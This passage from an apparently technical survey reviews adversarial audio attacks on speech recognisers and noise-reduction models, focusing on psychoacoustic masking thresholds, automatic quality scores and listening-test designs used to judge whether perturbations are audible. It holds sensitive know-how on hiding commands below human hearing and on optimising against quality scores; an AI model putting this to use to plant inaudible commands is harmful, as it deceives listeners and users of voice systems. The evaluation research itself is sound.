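Eisenhofer and colleagues later showed that attacks can hide below the hearing thresholds because Kaldi relies partly on sound that is inaudible according to the model of hearing. When they removed this sound from ordinary speech, the word error rate of an unmodified Kaldi system rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. As a defence, they trained a version on speech filtered in this way and limited to frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz. Its word error rate was 6.10%, and attacks on it needed stronger perturbations. The least noisy successful attacks had an average segmental SNR of 3.4 dB, compared with 8.7 dB for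 masked attacks on the unmodified system.

Schönherr and colleagues also ran listening tests. In the first, 22 listeners transcribed original and attacked speech about equally well, with word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61%, and none could make out the hidden commands. In the second, 27 listeners rated sound quality against the original. They rated attacks that used the thresholds higher than attacks that did not, but they normally rated the original higher still. For one recording of birdsong, they rated the attacks that used the thresholds close to the original.

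Qin and colleagues attacked another recogniser, Lingvo, and succeeded with all 1,000 of their test recordings. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed control questions, and asked each of the rest one of three questions. When people heard a single clip, they reported noise in 23% of the masked attacks and 19% of the clean recordings, which was not a statistically significant difference. They reported noise in 66% of the unmasked attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When people heard a masked attack and its original together, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether two clips were identical, people said yes for 76% of pairs with a masked attack and 85% of pairs that were identical.

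Masking made these attacks much harder to notice than Carlini and Wagner's, but listeners could still detect some of them when they could compare them with the original. The results do not show whether the thresholds were too high, because the finished perturbations may have exceeded them in some cells. Qin and colleagues penalised any excess over the threshold but did not prevent it.

A version designed to survive simulated rooms was far easier to hear. Listeners reported noise in 83% of those clips and 6% of the clean ones. Qin and colleagues computed the thresholds from the clean recording before the simulated room changed it, arguing that the room would affect the recording and the perturbation similarly. But a room can weaken a masker more than the sound it hides. If the 60 dB masker in the earlier example lost 10 dB on the way to the listener, the threshold near 1,170 Hz would fall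 from 32 to 18 dB.

Makarov and colleagues still used the tolerance when they attacked models that remove noise from speech, with settings from 0 to 40 dB. For one model, tightening the tolerance from 20 dB to zero made the perturbation stronger. Its average SNR fell from 12.9 dB to 8.5 dB, and an automatic quality score fell from 3.14 to 2.58. As in the 2018 attack, the thresholds scale down changes during the search, but the final perturbation can still exceed them, so readers need the measured excess as well as the tolerance.

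### Temporal masking and a safety offset

In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) also attacked models that remove background noise from speech. They wanted the input to sound unchanged to people and the model's output to be gibberish. Listeners had been able to detect the earlier masked attacks, so the researchers lowered every threshold by 12 dB. They also reduced the perturbation in each cell where it exceeded the threshold.

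The limits that researchers have used under the name of masking differ enormously. If each calculation began with the same threshold of 32 dB, the perturbation could reach these levels:

| Setting | Limit in the cell |
|---|---|
| Schwarzer and colleagues, clips for the listening test | 16 dB |
| Schwarzer and colleagues, main experiments | 20 dB |
| Qin and colleagues, threshold without an offset | 32 dB |
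| Makarov and colleagues, tolerance of 20 dB | 52 dB |
| Makarov and colleagues, tolerance of 40 dB | 72 dB |

The last limit is higher than the 60 dB masker that is supposed to hide the perturbation.

Schwarzer and colleagues also added temporal masking, which raises the threshold in some cells. They used 32-millisecond windows, starting every 16 milliseconds. The threshold in one window carries over to later windows at the same frequency, losing about 63% of its value every 50 milliseconds and ending after 100 milliseconds. It also carries back to earlier windows, but it loses the same share about every 6 milliseconds and ends after 20 milliseconds, so it reaches only the window just before. Each cell takes the highest of these thresholds.

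Even with these limits, the attacks made the output of three of the four models unintelligible, both with almost no background noise and with a lot of it. The fourth, Full-SubNet+, was less affected, but the researchers attributed this to numerical problems in computing the attack. A single perturbation meant for several recordings had to stay below the lowest of the recordings' thresholds in every cell, and it lowered the quality of the output only slightly.

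They also varied the offset. In a sample with moderate background noise, they heard crackling at 8 dB, which disappeared as they tightened the limit towards 16 dB. But most of their automatic quality measures showed no significant difference between the attacked inputs at the three settings.

### Comparing constraints at equal effect

A stricter limit usually weakens the attack, so a fair comparison has to hold the effect constant. Schwarzer and colleagues did this for one speech clip and one model, Demucs. They measured the effect with STOI, the automatic intelligibility score, by subtracting the score of the model's input from that of its output. Their full method, with temporal masking and a 12 dB offset, changed the score by about −1.1. They then adjusted three simpler limits until the attack had at least that effect:

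- a maximum norm of 0.04 on the perturbation's spectrum
- a Euclidean norm of 18 on its spectrum
- simultaneous masking alone, with an offset of 8.4 dB

They reported that the two norm limits allowed energy at frequencies and times where people notice it. They also tried Qin and colleagues' thresholds without an offset or any other adjustment. That attack had the largest effect, about −1.4, and the most audible artefacts. Because the program kept the perturbation within the thresholds in each cell, this result is more direct evidence that the thresholds themselves were too high, though it comes from a single clip.

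The researchers interpret the 3.6 dB difference between the offsets of 8.4 and 12 dB as the extra room that temporal masking gives the perturbation. That doesn't show that the full method makes the perturbation harder to hear. Its offset is stricter, but temporal masking raises the thresholds in some cells before the program subtracts the offset. Whether the result is less audible depends on whether people fail to hear the perturbation in those cells. Schwarzer and colleagues judged the clips themselves and published them, but they did not run a listening test on this comparison.

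### The listening test

They ran an ABX test on their main attacks with 15 audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory. Each participant heard 12 pairs of five-second clips, one with the perturbation and one without, from attacks on Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet. The clips contained reverberant speech with background noise 30 or 50 dB below it. The attacks in this test used the stricter offset of 16 dB, so the test doesn't establish how audible the attacks at 12 dB were.

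The listeners were right 59% of the time on average. The one-sided 95% lower bound was 47.8%, so the result was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. Scores varied considerably between people and between clips, and some of the differences may well have been audible. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledged that a less conservative analysis might have found a significant result, and described their result as preliminary support for imperceptibility. The result is still fairly strong evidence that the perturbations were hard to hear, because the listeners were experts who had the original for comparison and no time limit.

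The same people transcribed other clips. They understood the attacked speech reasonably well before the model processed it and almost none of it afterwards. An attack can therefore be hard to notice in the input but have an obvious effect on the output. When a person hears only the output, as on a video call, the ABX result does not measure what they would notice.

### Simulated rooms

For over-the-air attacks, Schwarzer and colleagues used room impulse responses to simulate how rooms would change the speech, the background noise and the perturbation. They applied the limit to the perturbation as changed by the room, which is closer to what a listener would hear than the perturbation in the file. This made the attack much harder to compute, and they relaxed the offset from 12 to 6 dB. In the example cell, the limit would rise from 20 to 26 dB.

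The attacks still worked against three of the four models, but slight crackling became audible. The researchers thought that in real settings people would find it hard to tell the crackling from minor distortion, but they did not test this on listeners. The ABX result does not cover these attacks, because it came from clips made with an offset 10 dB stricter.

The simulation also covers only one path through the room. Someone sitting elsewhere would hear the masker and the perturbation at different strengths, so the threshold would change too. The simulation leaves out the distortion, automatic volume control and compression that real equipment adds.

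### Playback volume

An audio file does not fix its playback volume, so the calculation may assume the wrong level. Turning up the volume raises the clean audio and the perturbation equally but does not change the threshold of hearing.

Consider two cells in the same file. One is the cell near 1,170 Hz, with a perturbation at 20 dB beneath the 60 dB masker. The other is at 1,000 Hz in a silent pause, with a perturbation at 0 dB. The formulas above give these levels, in dB SPL, when the listener changes the volume:

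| Volume | Threshold near masker | Perturbation there | Threshold in pause | Perturbation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB lower | 7 | 0 | 3 | −20 |
| As assumed | 32 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 dB higher | 59 | 40 | 3 | 20 |

At the higher volume, the perturbation in the pause rises from 3 dB below the threshold to 17 dB above it, though room noise might still mask it. The perturbation near the masker stays hidden by a wider margin than before, because masking extends to higher frequencies when the masker is louder.

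Turning the volume down can also make a perturbation audible. Without a safety offset, the perturbation near the masker could be as high as 32 dB. If everything were 20 dB quieter, the perturbation would be at 12 dB and the threshold at 7 dB, so the perturbation would be 5 dB above the threshold. A safety offset protects against this more reliably than against a large increase in volume, which can make the perturbation audible in a pause whatever the size of the fixed offset.

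The calculation usually assumes a level of 95 or 96 dB for the loudest cell, but ordinary conversation is at around 60 dB SPL, so most people would play speech more quietly. Perturbations hidden only by the threshold of hearing would then be even harder to hear. But the calculation would also overestimate how far the maskers reach towards higher frequencies, so it could treat some audible perturbations as masked. The program scales each recording separately, so a whisper and a shout get the same level at their loudest point, even if a listener plays them at very different volumes.

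Schwarzer and colleagues instead scaled the samples to between −1 and 1 and converted them to SPL explicitly. This makes the assumption clearer, but it is still just as hard to verify. They reported no playback level for their ABX test and recommended headphones without requiring them, so the volume at which the 59% result would hold is unknown.

### Different listeners and errors in the model

The range of frequencies that people can hear shrinks with age, as Eisenhofer and colleagues note, so a teenager may easily hear a faint, high-frequency sound that an older adult cannot. Practice also helps, and Qin and colleagues' listeners were about 3% better at spotting attacks in the second half of the session than in the first. One threshold cannot describe all listeners, which is a reason to report the variation between them as well as the average.

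The threshold of hearing comes from experiments with pure tones, while a perturbation usually covers many frequencies at once. The calculation checks each bin separately, but the ear combines the power within a critical band. With Qin and colleagues' settings, about 20 bins fit into one Bark near 1,000 Hz. If the perturbation were exactly at the threshold in all of them, its total power in that band would be about 13 dB above the limit for a single bin. Schwarzer and colleagues used shorter windows, which make the bins wider and reduce the excess to about 7 dB. This could partly explain why a safety offset is needed, although none of these studies isolated the cause.

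Long windows cause timing errors. If a loud word begins near the end of a 128-millisecond window, the calculation treats the whole window as masked, including about a tenth of a second of silence before the word. In Schwarzer and colleagues' model, a sound masks at most the 20 milliseconds before it, so a listener might hear the perturbation in the rest of that silence. Audio engineers call the same fault in compressed music pre-echo, and shorter windows reduce it.

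Schwarzer and colleagues chose their settings by listening to many attacks themselves, so the 12 dB offset partly corrects for errors like these in their calculation, on the speech they tested. The offset might need to be larger or smaller for music, longer windows or a different way of finding maskers, and determining that would require a new listening test.

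## Automatic quality scores and learned perceptual distances

Most automatic quality scores estimate how listeners would rate a whole recording, whereas a masking model estimates which parts of a perturbation people can hear. Engineers developed these scores to avoid running a new listening test every time they changed a telephone network, music encoder or noise-reduction program. Researchers on adversarial audio now use them too, usually to support the claim that an attack is hard to notice. Whether a score can support that claim depends on what it was designed to predict.

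| Score | What it estimates | Reference | Scale | Better or closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | Quality of telephone speech | Clean recording | About 1 to 4.6 | Higher |
| POLQA | Quality of speech on newer networks | Clean recording | 1 to 5 | Higher |
| ViSQOL | Quality of speech or music | Clean recording | 1 to 5 | Higher |
| PEAQ | How noticeable and annoying faults in encoded music are | Clean recording | −4 to 0 | Higher |
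| STOI | Intelligibility of speech | Clean recording | −1 to 1 | Higher |
| Log-spectral distance | Difference between two spectra | Clean recording | 0 dB upwards | Lower |
| Mel-cepstral distance | Difference in the broad shape of two spectra | Clean recording | 0 dB upwards | Lower |
| NISQA | Quality of speech | None | 1 to 5 | Higher |
| DNSMOS | Quality of speech after noise reduction | None | 1 to 5 | Higher |
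| CDPAM | How different two recordings sound | Clean recording | 0 upwards | Lower |
| Fréchet audio distance | Difference between two sets of recordings | Set of recordings | 0 upwards | Lower |

The 1-to-5 scales imitate the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A rating of 4 means that listeners think the speech sounds good, but they might still hear at once that it differs from the original.

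### Speech and audio quality

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is the most common of these scores in speech research. *The PESQetarian* (De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) outlines how it works. PESQ first matches the two recordings in level and time. It then converts both into an approximation of what the ear registers at each moment and frequency, adds up the differences, and converts the total into a predicted opinion score.

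*Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) compared several versions of PESQ on the same recordings. The original version imitates a telephone handset and strongly weakens sound below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz, so it can largely miss a whistle at 5,000 Hz. A later wideband version covers 50 to 7,000 Hz. The two versions' scores for a single recording differed by as much as 1.86 points. In 2018 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which published PESQ, acknowledged that the wideband version used incorrect filters and gave scores about 0.8 too low on average. Correcting the filters raised scores by up to 1.30 points in the comparison, but the free programs that most researchers used did not include the correction. A PESQ score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version and the program.

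De Oliveira and colleagues note that, under the ITU's guidance for PESQ, the reference should contain at least 3.2 seconds of active speech, although common programs will score shorter files. By that standard, PESQ is unsuitable for the one-second commands that many attack papers use.

The ITU has replaced PESQ with POLQA. According to the *POLQA White Paper*, three companies and research organisations developed POLQA between 2006 and 2011 and license it commercially. The ITU's page for the 2001 standard lists PESQ as out of date and deleted on 5 January 2024, while Torcoli and colleagues date the withdrawal to 2018. Researchers have mostly kept using PESQ. Torcoli and colleagues found over 4,600 search results for PESQ in scholarly works from 2024 and little more than 100 for POLQA.

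PESQ's code is freely available, but there are legal limits on its use. A 2005 rights notice in a copy of the ITU's code posted by Guse (2014) lets people use the code to understand the algorithm, evaluate how well it predicts speech quality, measure how much computation it needs and check other implementations. Almost any other use requires a licence, and scoring attacks for a paper does not clearly fall within the exceptions. Rousell, writing to a hearing-research mailing list on behalf of the licence holder OPTICOM, said that academics could qualify for free access for a limited time, but that commercially sponsored studies needed a paid licence before releasing results. Patents usually last 20 years, so some of those on PESQ may have expired, but copyright lasts much longer.

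ViSQOL (Chinen, Lim and colleagues, 2020, *ViSQOL v3*) is a free alternative. It divides both recordings into frequency bands that resemble the ear's, cuts them into patches of about half a second, and aligns the patches. It then measures how similar each pair is and converts the similarities into a predicted opinion score. It has one mode for speech and another for music and general audio.

Small differences in ViSQOL scores can matter. In Google's tests of video calls, average scores ranged from 4.21 to 4.28 on good connections and from 3.72 to 3.94 on extremely poor ones. Earlier versions gave very low similarity when a nearly silent reference gained a little inaudible background noise. The 2020 version sets a minimum level to prevent this. Chinen and colleagues warn that the absolute score may not be meaningful for sounds very different from those ViSQOL was originally designed for. That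 warning applies to adversarial perturbations, since the designers worked with faults from networks and encoders.

PEAQ, an ITU standard for testing music encoders, comes closest to measuring perceptibility. It passes the original and attacked recordings through a model of hearing, calculates several kinds of difference and combines them with a small neural network. A score of 0 means that listeners should not perceive any difference, −1 means perceptible but not annoying, and −4 means very annoying. PEAQ therefore predicts what an attack paper needs to know, which is whether listeners will notice the change, but it was calibrated on encoding faults, so its predictions need checking on attacks.

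### Intelligibility and audible change

STOI estimates how well people would understand speech. Taal, Hendriks and colleagues (2011), in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech*, designed it for speech that has gone through noise reduction. The calculation has five steps:

1. Convert both recordings to 10,000 samples per second.
2. Cut them into overlapping frames of about 26 milliseconds, and drop every frame in which the clean speech is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame.
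3. Measure the level of each remaining frame in 15 frequency bands, centred from 150 to about 4,300 Hz.
4. In each band, take stretches of 384 milliseconds and calculate how closely the rises and falls in the attacked speech follow those in the clean speech.
5. Average the results over all bands and stretches.

The fourth step produces a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. MathWorks, which sells software that computes STOI, gives the full range as −1 to 1. Because the score can be negative, an attack by Schwarzer and colleagues could lower it by about 1.1.

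These steps suit measuring intelligibility, but they remove much of what makes a perturbation noticeable. In the ten-second recording from earlier, the pauses are almost 48 dB quieter than the speech, so STOI would drop all three seconds of pauses and the hiss in them. It would also miss a loud whistle at 7,000 Hz, because audio sampled 10,000 times per second can't carry frequencies above 5,000 Hz.

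An attack can therefore have almost perfect STOI and still be obvious, just as people can follow every word of a phone call over a noisy line. The attacked speech in *TransferBreaker*, for example, had nearly perfect STOI but mediocre PESQ.

### Spectral distances and phase

Log-spectral distance compares the levels of two recordings in decibels. If Lₖ and L′ₖ are the levels of the clean and attacked audio in frequency bin k of a short window, the distance for that window is

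d = √((1/K) Σ (Lₖ − L′ₖ)²),

where K is the number of bins. The program averages d over all windows. Some papers leave out the square root, which changes the scale.

Log-spectral distance compares decibels, so it gives quiet pauses as much weight as loud speech. In the pauses of the ten-second example, the hiss raises the total power fivefold, or by 7 dB, while in the loudest parts of the speech it changes the level by a tiny fraction of a decibel. Whole-file SNR gives more weight to the loud parts. But log-spectral distance can also be large when both the original background and the added noise are too quiet to hear.

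Mel-cepstral distance compares only the broad shape of the spectrum. The program groups frequencies on a scale that resembles human pitch perception, takes logarithms and summarises each window with a small set of coefficients, cᵢ for the clean audio and c′ᵢ for the attacked audio. A common formula is

d = (10/ln 10) √(2 Σ (cᵢ − c′ᵢ)²).

A distance based on the broad shape of the spectrum works well for comparing the tone of two voices. However, it can be small even when an added whistle is easy to hear, because a thin whistle has little effect on that shape.

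Both distances leave out phase, which describes where each component is in its cycle. SNR includes it, and Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GOMPSNR*, argue that this is a major reason why SNR predicts audio quality poorly. If a component has magnitude A in the clean recording and B in the altered one, and their phases differ by φ, SNR counts the squared error as

A² + B² − 2AB cos φ.

Suppose a program reproduces every magnitude exactly but shifts every phase by 60 degrees. The error then has as much power as the recording, so the SNR is 0 dB, even though the result could sound almost the same as the original.

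GOMPSNR changes the last term. For each cell it takes nine phase errors, one for the phase itself and eight for the differences between the cell's phase and those of its neighbours. With each error expressed as an angle between 0 and π and their average written as m, the squared error becomes

A² + B² − 2AB(1 − m/π).

A uniform shift of 60 degrees leaves the differences between neighbours unchanged, so eight of the nine errors are zero. GOMPSNR is about 11 dB in this case.

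Dai and colleagues tested GOMPSNR on speech from a vocoder, a program that rebuilds a waveform from a summary of its spectrum. SNR had a correlation of at most 0.1 with each of five automatic quality scores, including PESQ and NISQA. GOMPSNR agreed with most of them much better. They did not run a new listening test, so GOMPSNR may share errors with the scores they checked it against. Its advantage may be smaller for ordinary attacks, because a vocoder creates its own phases, whereas an attack that adds hiss leaves the clean waveform intact. The measure seems more relevant to attacks that regenerate, delay or filter the recording.

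### Scores without a clean recording and learned distances

NISQA and DNSMOS need only the recording being tested. Each is a neural network trained on listeners' ratings to predict an opinion score from a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. NISQA also estimates noisiness, colouration, interruptions and loudness separately. DNSMOS is designed for speech after noise reduction, and one version gives separate scores for the voice, the background and the overall result.

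A poor score from either network could come from the attack or from a bad original recording. Scoring the clean audio as well can partly solve this. Even then, an unchanged score would not show that the two recordings sound alike, because one pleasant voice could replace another without changing the score.

CDPAM compares two recordings directly. Its neural network converts each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the sound, and calculates the distance between the two embeddings. Its training included people's judgements of whether recordings sounded different, so it is designed to measure something close to perceptibility.

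Fréchet audio distance also uses embeddings, but it compares sets of recordings. The program calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of each set's embeddings, and then

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It was popular first for judging whether generated music resembles real music as a whole. For a single pair, researchers can treat short stretches of each recording as a set. The calculation then discards the order of those stretches, and the result depends heavily on which network supplied the embeddings.

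### A large listening test on altered music

In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested many of these measures against listeners' judgments. They took 3,000 ten-second reference clips from 1,000 music tracks and altered each in six ways, producing 18,000 pairs. Three alterations added noise that was either normally distributed around zero, kept within a maximum norm, or confined to a single band of hearing. The others changed the pitch by up to five semitones, changed the speed by up to 20%, or reduced the difference between loud and quiet passages.

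The 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a background in music, listened on their own headphones. At least five people rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a second task, listeners heard a reference and two altered versions of it and chose the version that sounded more like the reference. Each reference had six altered versions, which make 15 possible pairings, so the 3,000 references gave 45,000 trials. Each version's score was the number of times listeners chose it.

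Liu and colleagues measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure sorts the recordings in the same order as listeners and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On the ratings, the existing measures ranged from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for the best Fréchet audio distance. Agreement with the forced choices was generally better. The results on the test set were:

| Measure | Rank correlation with forced choices |
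|---|---|
| CDPAM | 0.22 |
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.32 |
| Fréchet audio distance, VGGish embeddings | 0.33 |
| Fréchet audio distance, MERT embeddings | 0.44 |
| MERT with a simple trained addition | 0.55 |
| PAMT, their trained model | 0.65 |

The best existing measure used embeddings from MERT, a network trained on large amounts of music. PAMT adds a second network to MERT and trains it to give a clip and its altered copies similar embeddings, and to place other clips further away. The point at which to stop training was chosen by agreement with listeners on held-out data.

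The figure of 0.65 may not hold for real attacks. The perturbations were simulated, not designed to fool a particular model. PAMT was trained and tested on the same six types of perturbation, and the test set was a fifth of the same collection. During training, the network also received the settings of each perturbation, which someone measuring an unfamiliar attack would usually not know.

The forced choices also don't measure whether people noticed a change. If listeners must choose between a clip with faint hiss and one that is five semitones too high, they will choose the hiss whether or not they can hear it. A version could win all five of its comparisons and still be plainly different from the reference. Liu and colleagues report that PAMT separated noticeable from imperceptible changes with an F₁ score of 81.2% (a combination of how many it found and how often it was right), but they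 based this on the forced choices, in which nobody said whether a change was audible.

The low figure for SNR also needs careful interpretation. SNR overstates the difference when speed changes, as it does with other timing changes, so a comparison across noise, pitch and speed partly tests it on changes it isn't suited to measure.

### Scores fitted for attack research

Some attack researchers have collected ratings and built their own scores. For *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) asked 35 students to compare 60 pairs of five-second music clips. The altered clips contained either extra musical notes or noise at SNRs from 0 to 15 dB. Listeners rated each difference from 0 to 5, where values below 1 meant the change was imperceptible and values above 4 meant it was very noisy.

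Duan and colleagues then measured how far each pair differed in pitch, rhythm, timbre (what makes a violin sound unlike a trumpet) and loudness. They calculated each feature frame by frame and aligned the two sequences, allowing for small differences in timing. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the average rating from the four differences. They call the prediction quantified deviation, or qDev.

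qDev's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.96, compared with 0.39 for the Euclidean norm, 0.09 for the maximum norm and 0.01 for SNR. However, the 0.96 appears to come from the same 60 pairs the researchers used to fit qDev, so it probably overstates how well qDev predicts ratings of new music.

A later test on new clips gives a better idea of qDev's error. Duan and colleagues made the clips with four attack methods and played them to 14 of the original listeners and 15 new ones. The mean squared error rose from 0.15 on the original pairs to 0.41 for the earlier listeners and 0.58 for the new ones. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points. On the rating scale, a value between 1 and 2 meant that people noticed something only after many hearings, and one between 2 and 3 meant that they noticed a slight noise. With a typical error of 0.8, a qDev of 1.6 leaves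 considerable doubt about which description new listeners would choose.

The score also depended on having similar sounds in its training data. When Duan and colleagues fitted it without the noisy clips, the error for the earlier listeners rose from 0.41 to 2.01. They cautioned that a difference as small as that between 2.0 and 2.1 may not be meaningful.

*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), on attacks against speaker recognition, used the same procedure to build a speech regression score. Thirty students compared 90 altered speech clips with the originals. A third of the clips had added noise, a third had environmental sounds such as wind or traffic, and a third had changes in pitch or rhythm. The rank correlations with listeners' ratings varied greatly by type:

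| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch or rhythm | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech regression score | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Euclidean norm | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |

The norm should correlate negatively with the ratings, because stronger perturbations should get lower ratings. For noise alone, the norm ranked the clips better than the fitted score did, but it failed when the comparison mixed different kinds of sound. Simple measures may therefore be adequate for comparing two versions of one noise attack, even if they don't work for comparing that attack with one that adds birdsong.

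The fitted score appears to have the same advantage as qDev, since the comparison seems to use the clips it was trained on. A more serious problem for measuring perceptibility is that listeners rated how similar the speakers sounded, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). Someone talking beside a noisy brook is still recognisably the same person, so a clip could get a 7 even if every listener heard the water. This may help explain why environmental sounds got the best ratings overall. The score estimates whether the voice seems to belong to the same speaker, which matters for some attacks, but not whether people notice the added sound.

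### Optimising against a score

An attacker can use a quality score to guide the search, keeping changes that improve the score and rejecting those that do not. The score is then no longer independent evidence of the result's quality. Every score estimates listeners' ratings with some error, so a search for the highest score favours both recordings that sound good and recordings that the formula overrates. As the search continues, more of the improvement may come from these errors.

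De Oliveira and colleagues showed this with PESQ. They trained a noise-reduction model to maximise it and raised the average score from 1.97 for the noisy speech to 3.82, which would normally count as excellent. Ten audio experts rated the model's output below the noisy speech, probably because the output contained high-pitched artefacts.

Another of their models exploited a weakness in PESQ by adding a very loud click at the start of each recording. When the researchers replaced only the first sample of each noisy recording with a huge value, the average PESQ rose to 3.46. PESQ matches the two recordings by their total power, so the click threw off its estimate of the speech level and made it underestimate the noise. The program did not count the click itself as a difference between the recordings because it multiplies the first sample by zero when it cuts the audio into windows.

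Their last experiment most resembled an adversarial attack. In six noisy recordings, they adjusted almost every sample separately to improve an approximation of PESQ, which rose from 1.89 to 4.40. The official PESQ rose less, from 1.91 to 3.76, so part of the gain came from flaws in the approximation. POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73.

Torcoli and colleagues found the same problem in other people's data. PESQ's correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.73 to 0.85 in two listening tests on speech enhancement, but only 0.28 in a test that included a method optimised for PESQ.

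Reporting a second score that the search did not use can help, as POLQA did here, but it can also mislead if it measures something other than quality. The model with the PESQ of 3.82 raised an extended version of STOI, an intelligibility score, from 0.79 to 0.84. A paper that reported only those two scores would have shown better quality and intelligibility for speech that listeners disliked.

Scores made for attacks are also weak evidence by themselves if the attack was optimised to do well on them. Duan and colleagues searched for music perturbations with low qDev, and the parrot-trained attack included the speech regression score in its search, so both papers also asked people to rate the results. In the speech study, 45 new students gave the attack an average of 5.39 out of 7 when the original and target speakers had the same gender, compared with 4.61 and 3.62 for two earlier attacks.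 The fitted score had ranked the three attacks in the same order. Liu and colleagues likewise used PAMT to limit the attacks on which they trained more robust music classifiers, but they did not report a listening test of those attacks. The correlation of 0.65 came from perturbations that were not optimised against PAMT, so it does not show how those attacks would sound.

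## Listening tests

Researchers need listening tests to find out whether people notice an attack, because automatic scores only estimate what listeners would say. The results depend on which recordings listeners hear together and what they have to decide.

| Design | What the listener does | What it measures | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABX | Says whether X is A or B | Whether any difference is audible | 50% correct |
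| Same or different | Says whether two clips are identical | Whether any difference is audible | Depends on how readily the listener says "different" |
| Two-alternative forced choice | Picks the clip that has a stated property | Whether people can hear that property | 50% correct |
| Hidden-reference test | Grades two clips against the original, one of which is the original | Size of a barely audible difference | Average difference near zero |
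| MUSHRA | Grades many versions against the original | How clearly audible faults compare | Same grades for every version |
| Similarity or opinion rating | Rates a pair or a single clip on a short scale | Likeness or quality | No fixed value |
| Naturalness rating | Rates one clip without the original | Whether the clip sounds tampered with | Same ratings as clean clips |
| Transcription | Writes down the words | Whether speech is intelligible | Near 0% correct |

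### Telling two recordings apart

In an ABX trial, a program randomly assigns the clean and attacked recordings to A and B, then picks one of them to be X. The listener decides whether X is A or B. This doesn't require knowing what the attack sounds like or which version is worse, so the test can detect any audible difference.

Its weakness is that listeners have to compare X with sounds they heard earlier. Memory for sound is reliable only in the short term, according to the ITU's standard for barely audible faults, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015). The ITU therefore recommends letting listeners switch almost instantly between closely aligned recordings, with a fade of about 40 milliseconds to prevent a click.

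In a two-alternative forced choice, the listener hears two clips and picks the one with a stated property, such as added noise. This is usually easier than ABX. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, assumes that a listener's impression of the same sound varies randomly from one hearing to the next. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average impressions of the two recordings, in standard deviations. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, an unbiased listener should be correct this often:

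- Forced choice: Φ(d′/√2)
- ABX: Φ(d′/√2)Φ(d′/2) + Φ(−d′/√2)Φ(−d′/2)

A d′ of 0.75 gives 70% correct answers in the forced-choice test but only 56% in ABX. The ABX formula assumes that listeners decide in one particular way, so the comparison is approximate. Still, an ABX score slightly above 50% can come from a difference that the same listeners would hear fairly often if they knew what to listen for.

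A same-or-different test, such as the one Qin and colleagues ran, needs some identical pairs to measure how often people report differences that aren't there, because some people say "different" whenever they are unsure. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), 35 participants each heard 30 pairs, of which 21 contained an attack and nine were identical. Participants could replay the clips without a time limit.

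### Rating the difference

Similarity and opinion ratings, such as those Liu and colleagues collected for altered music, measure how large or unpleasant a change seems, so a high rating doesn't show that listeners failed to notice the change.

The ITU's test for small faults has listeners both detect a change and rate it. Each listener hears three recordings. A is always the original, while B and C are a hidden copy of the original and the altered version, in random order. The listener grades B and C against A from 5.0 (imperceptible) to 1.0 (very annoying), and the experimenter subtracts the hidden copy's grade from the altered version's. Listeners who can't tell the two apart will mark down the hidden copy about as often as the altered version, so their average difference will be close to zero.

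MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) is for larger faults. The procedure, from the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), has four steps:

1. The listener gets the original, labelled as such, and up to 12 unlabelled versions.
2. The unlabelled versions include a hidden copy of the original and at least two anchors, which are deliberately degraded copies. One standard anchor lacks everything above 3,500 Hz and the other everything above 7,000 Hz.
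3. The listener switches freely between all of them.
4. The listener grades each unlabelled version from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent).

This works well when every fault is easy to hear and the hard part is deciding which is worse. Scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80, and the ITU warns that a test may be invalid if most conditions score between 80 and 100. A barely audible perturbation, such as a faint hiss, would score in that top range because it is minor compared with a copy as muffled as a telephone call. A listener who hears the hiss might give 97, and one who doesn't might give 100.

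The screening rules don't solve this. They exclude people who grade the hidden original below 90 in more than 15% of items. Someone who gave the hidden original 92 and the attack 98 on every item would stay in the panel, despite mistaking the attack for the original.

The standard anchors are also poorly suited to attack research. Speech sampled at 16,000 Hz contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so the 7,000 Hz anchor removes very little. The ITU advises using anchors that resemble the faults under test, and Eisenhofer and colleagues chose one that sounded similar to their attacks but noisier. Ranking sound quality was a reasonable way for them to confirm that their defence forced attackers to make audible changes, but it is less suitable for testing attacks designed to be inaudible. Vadillo and Santana make this criticism of the MUSHRA test by Schönherr and colleagues, noting that dedicated tests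 exist for small faults.

### Judging a clip without the original

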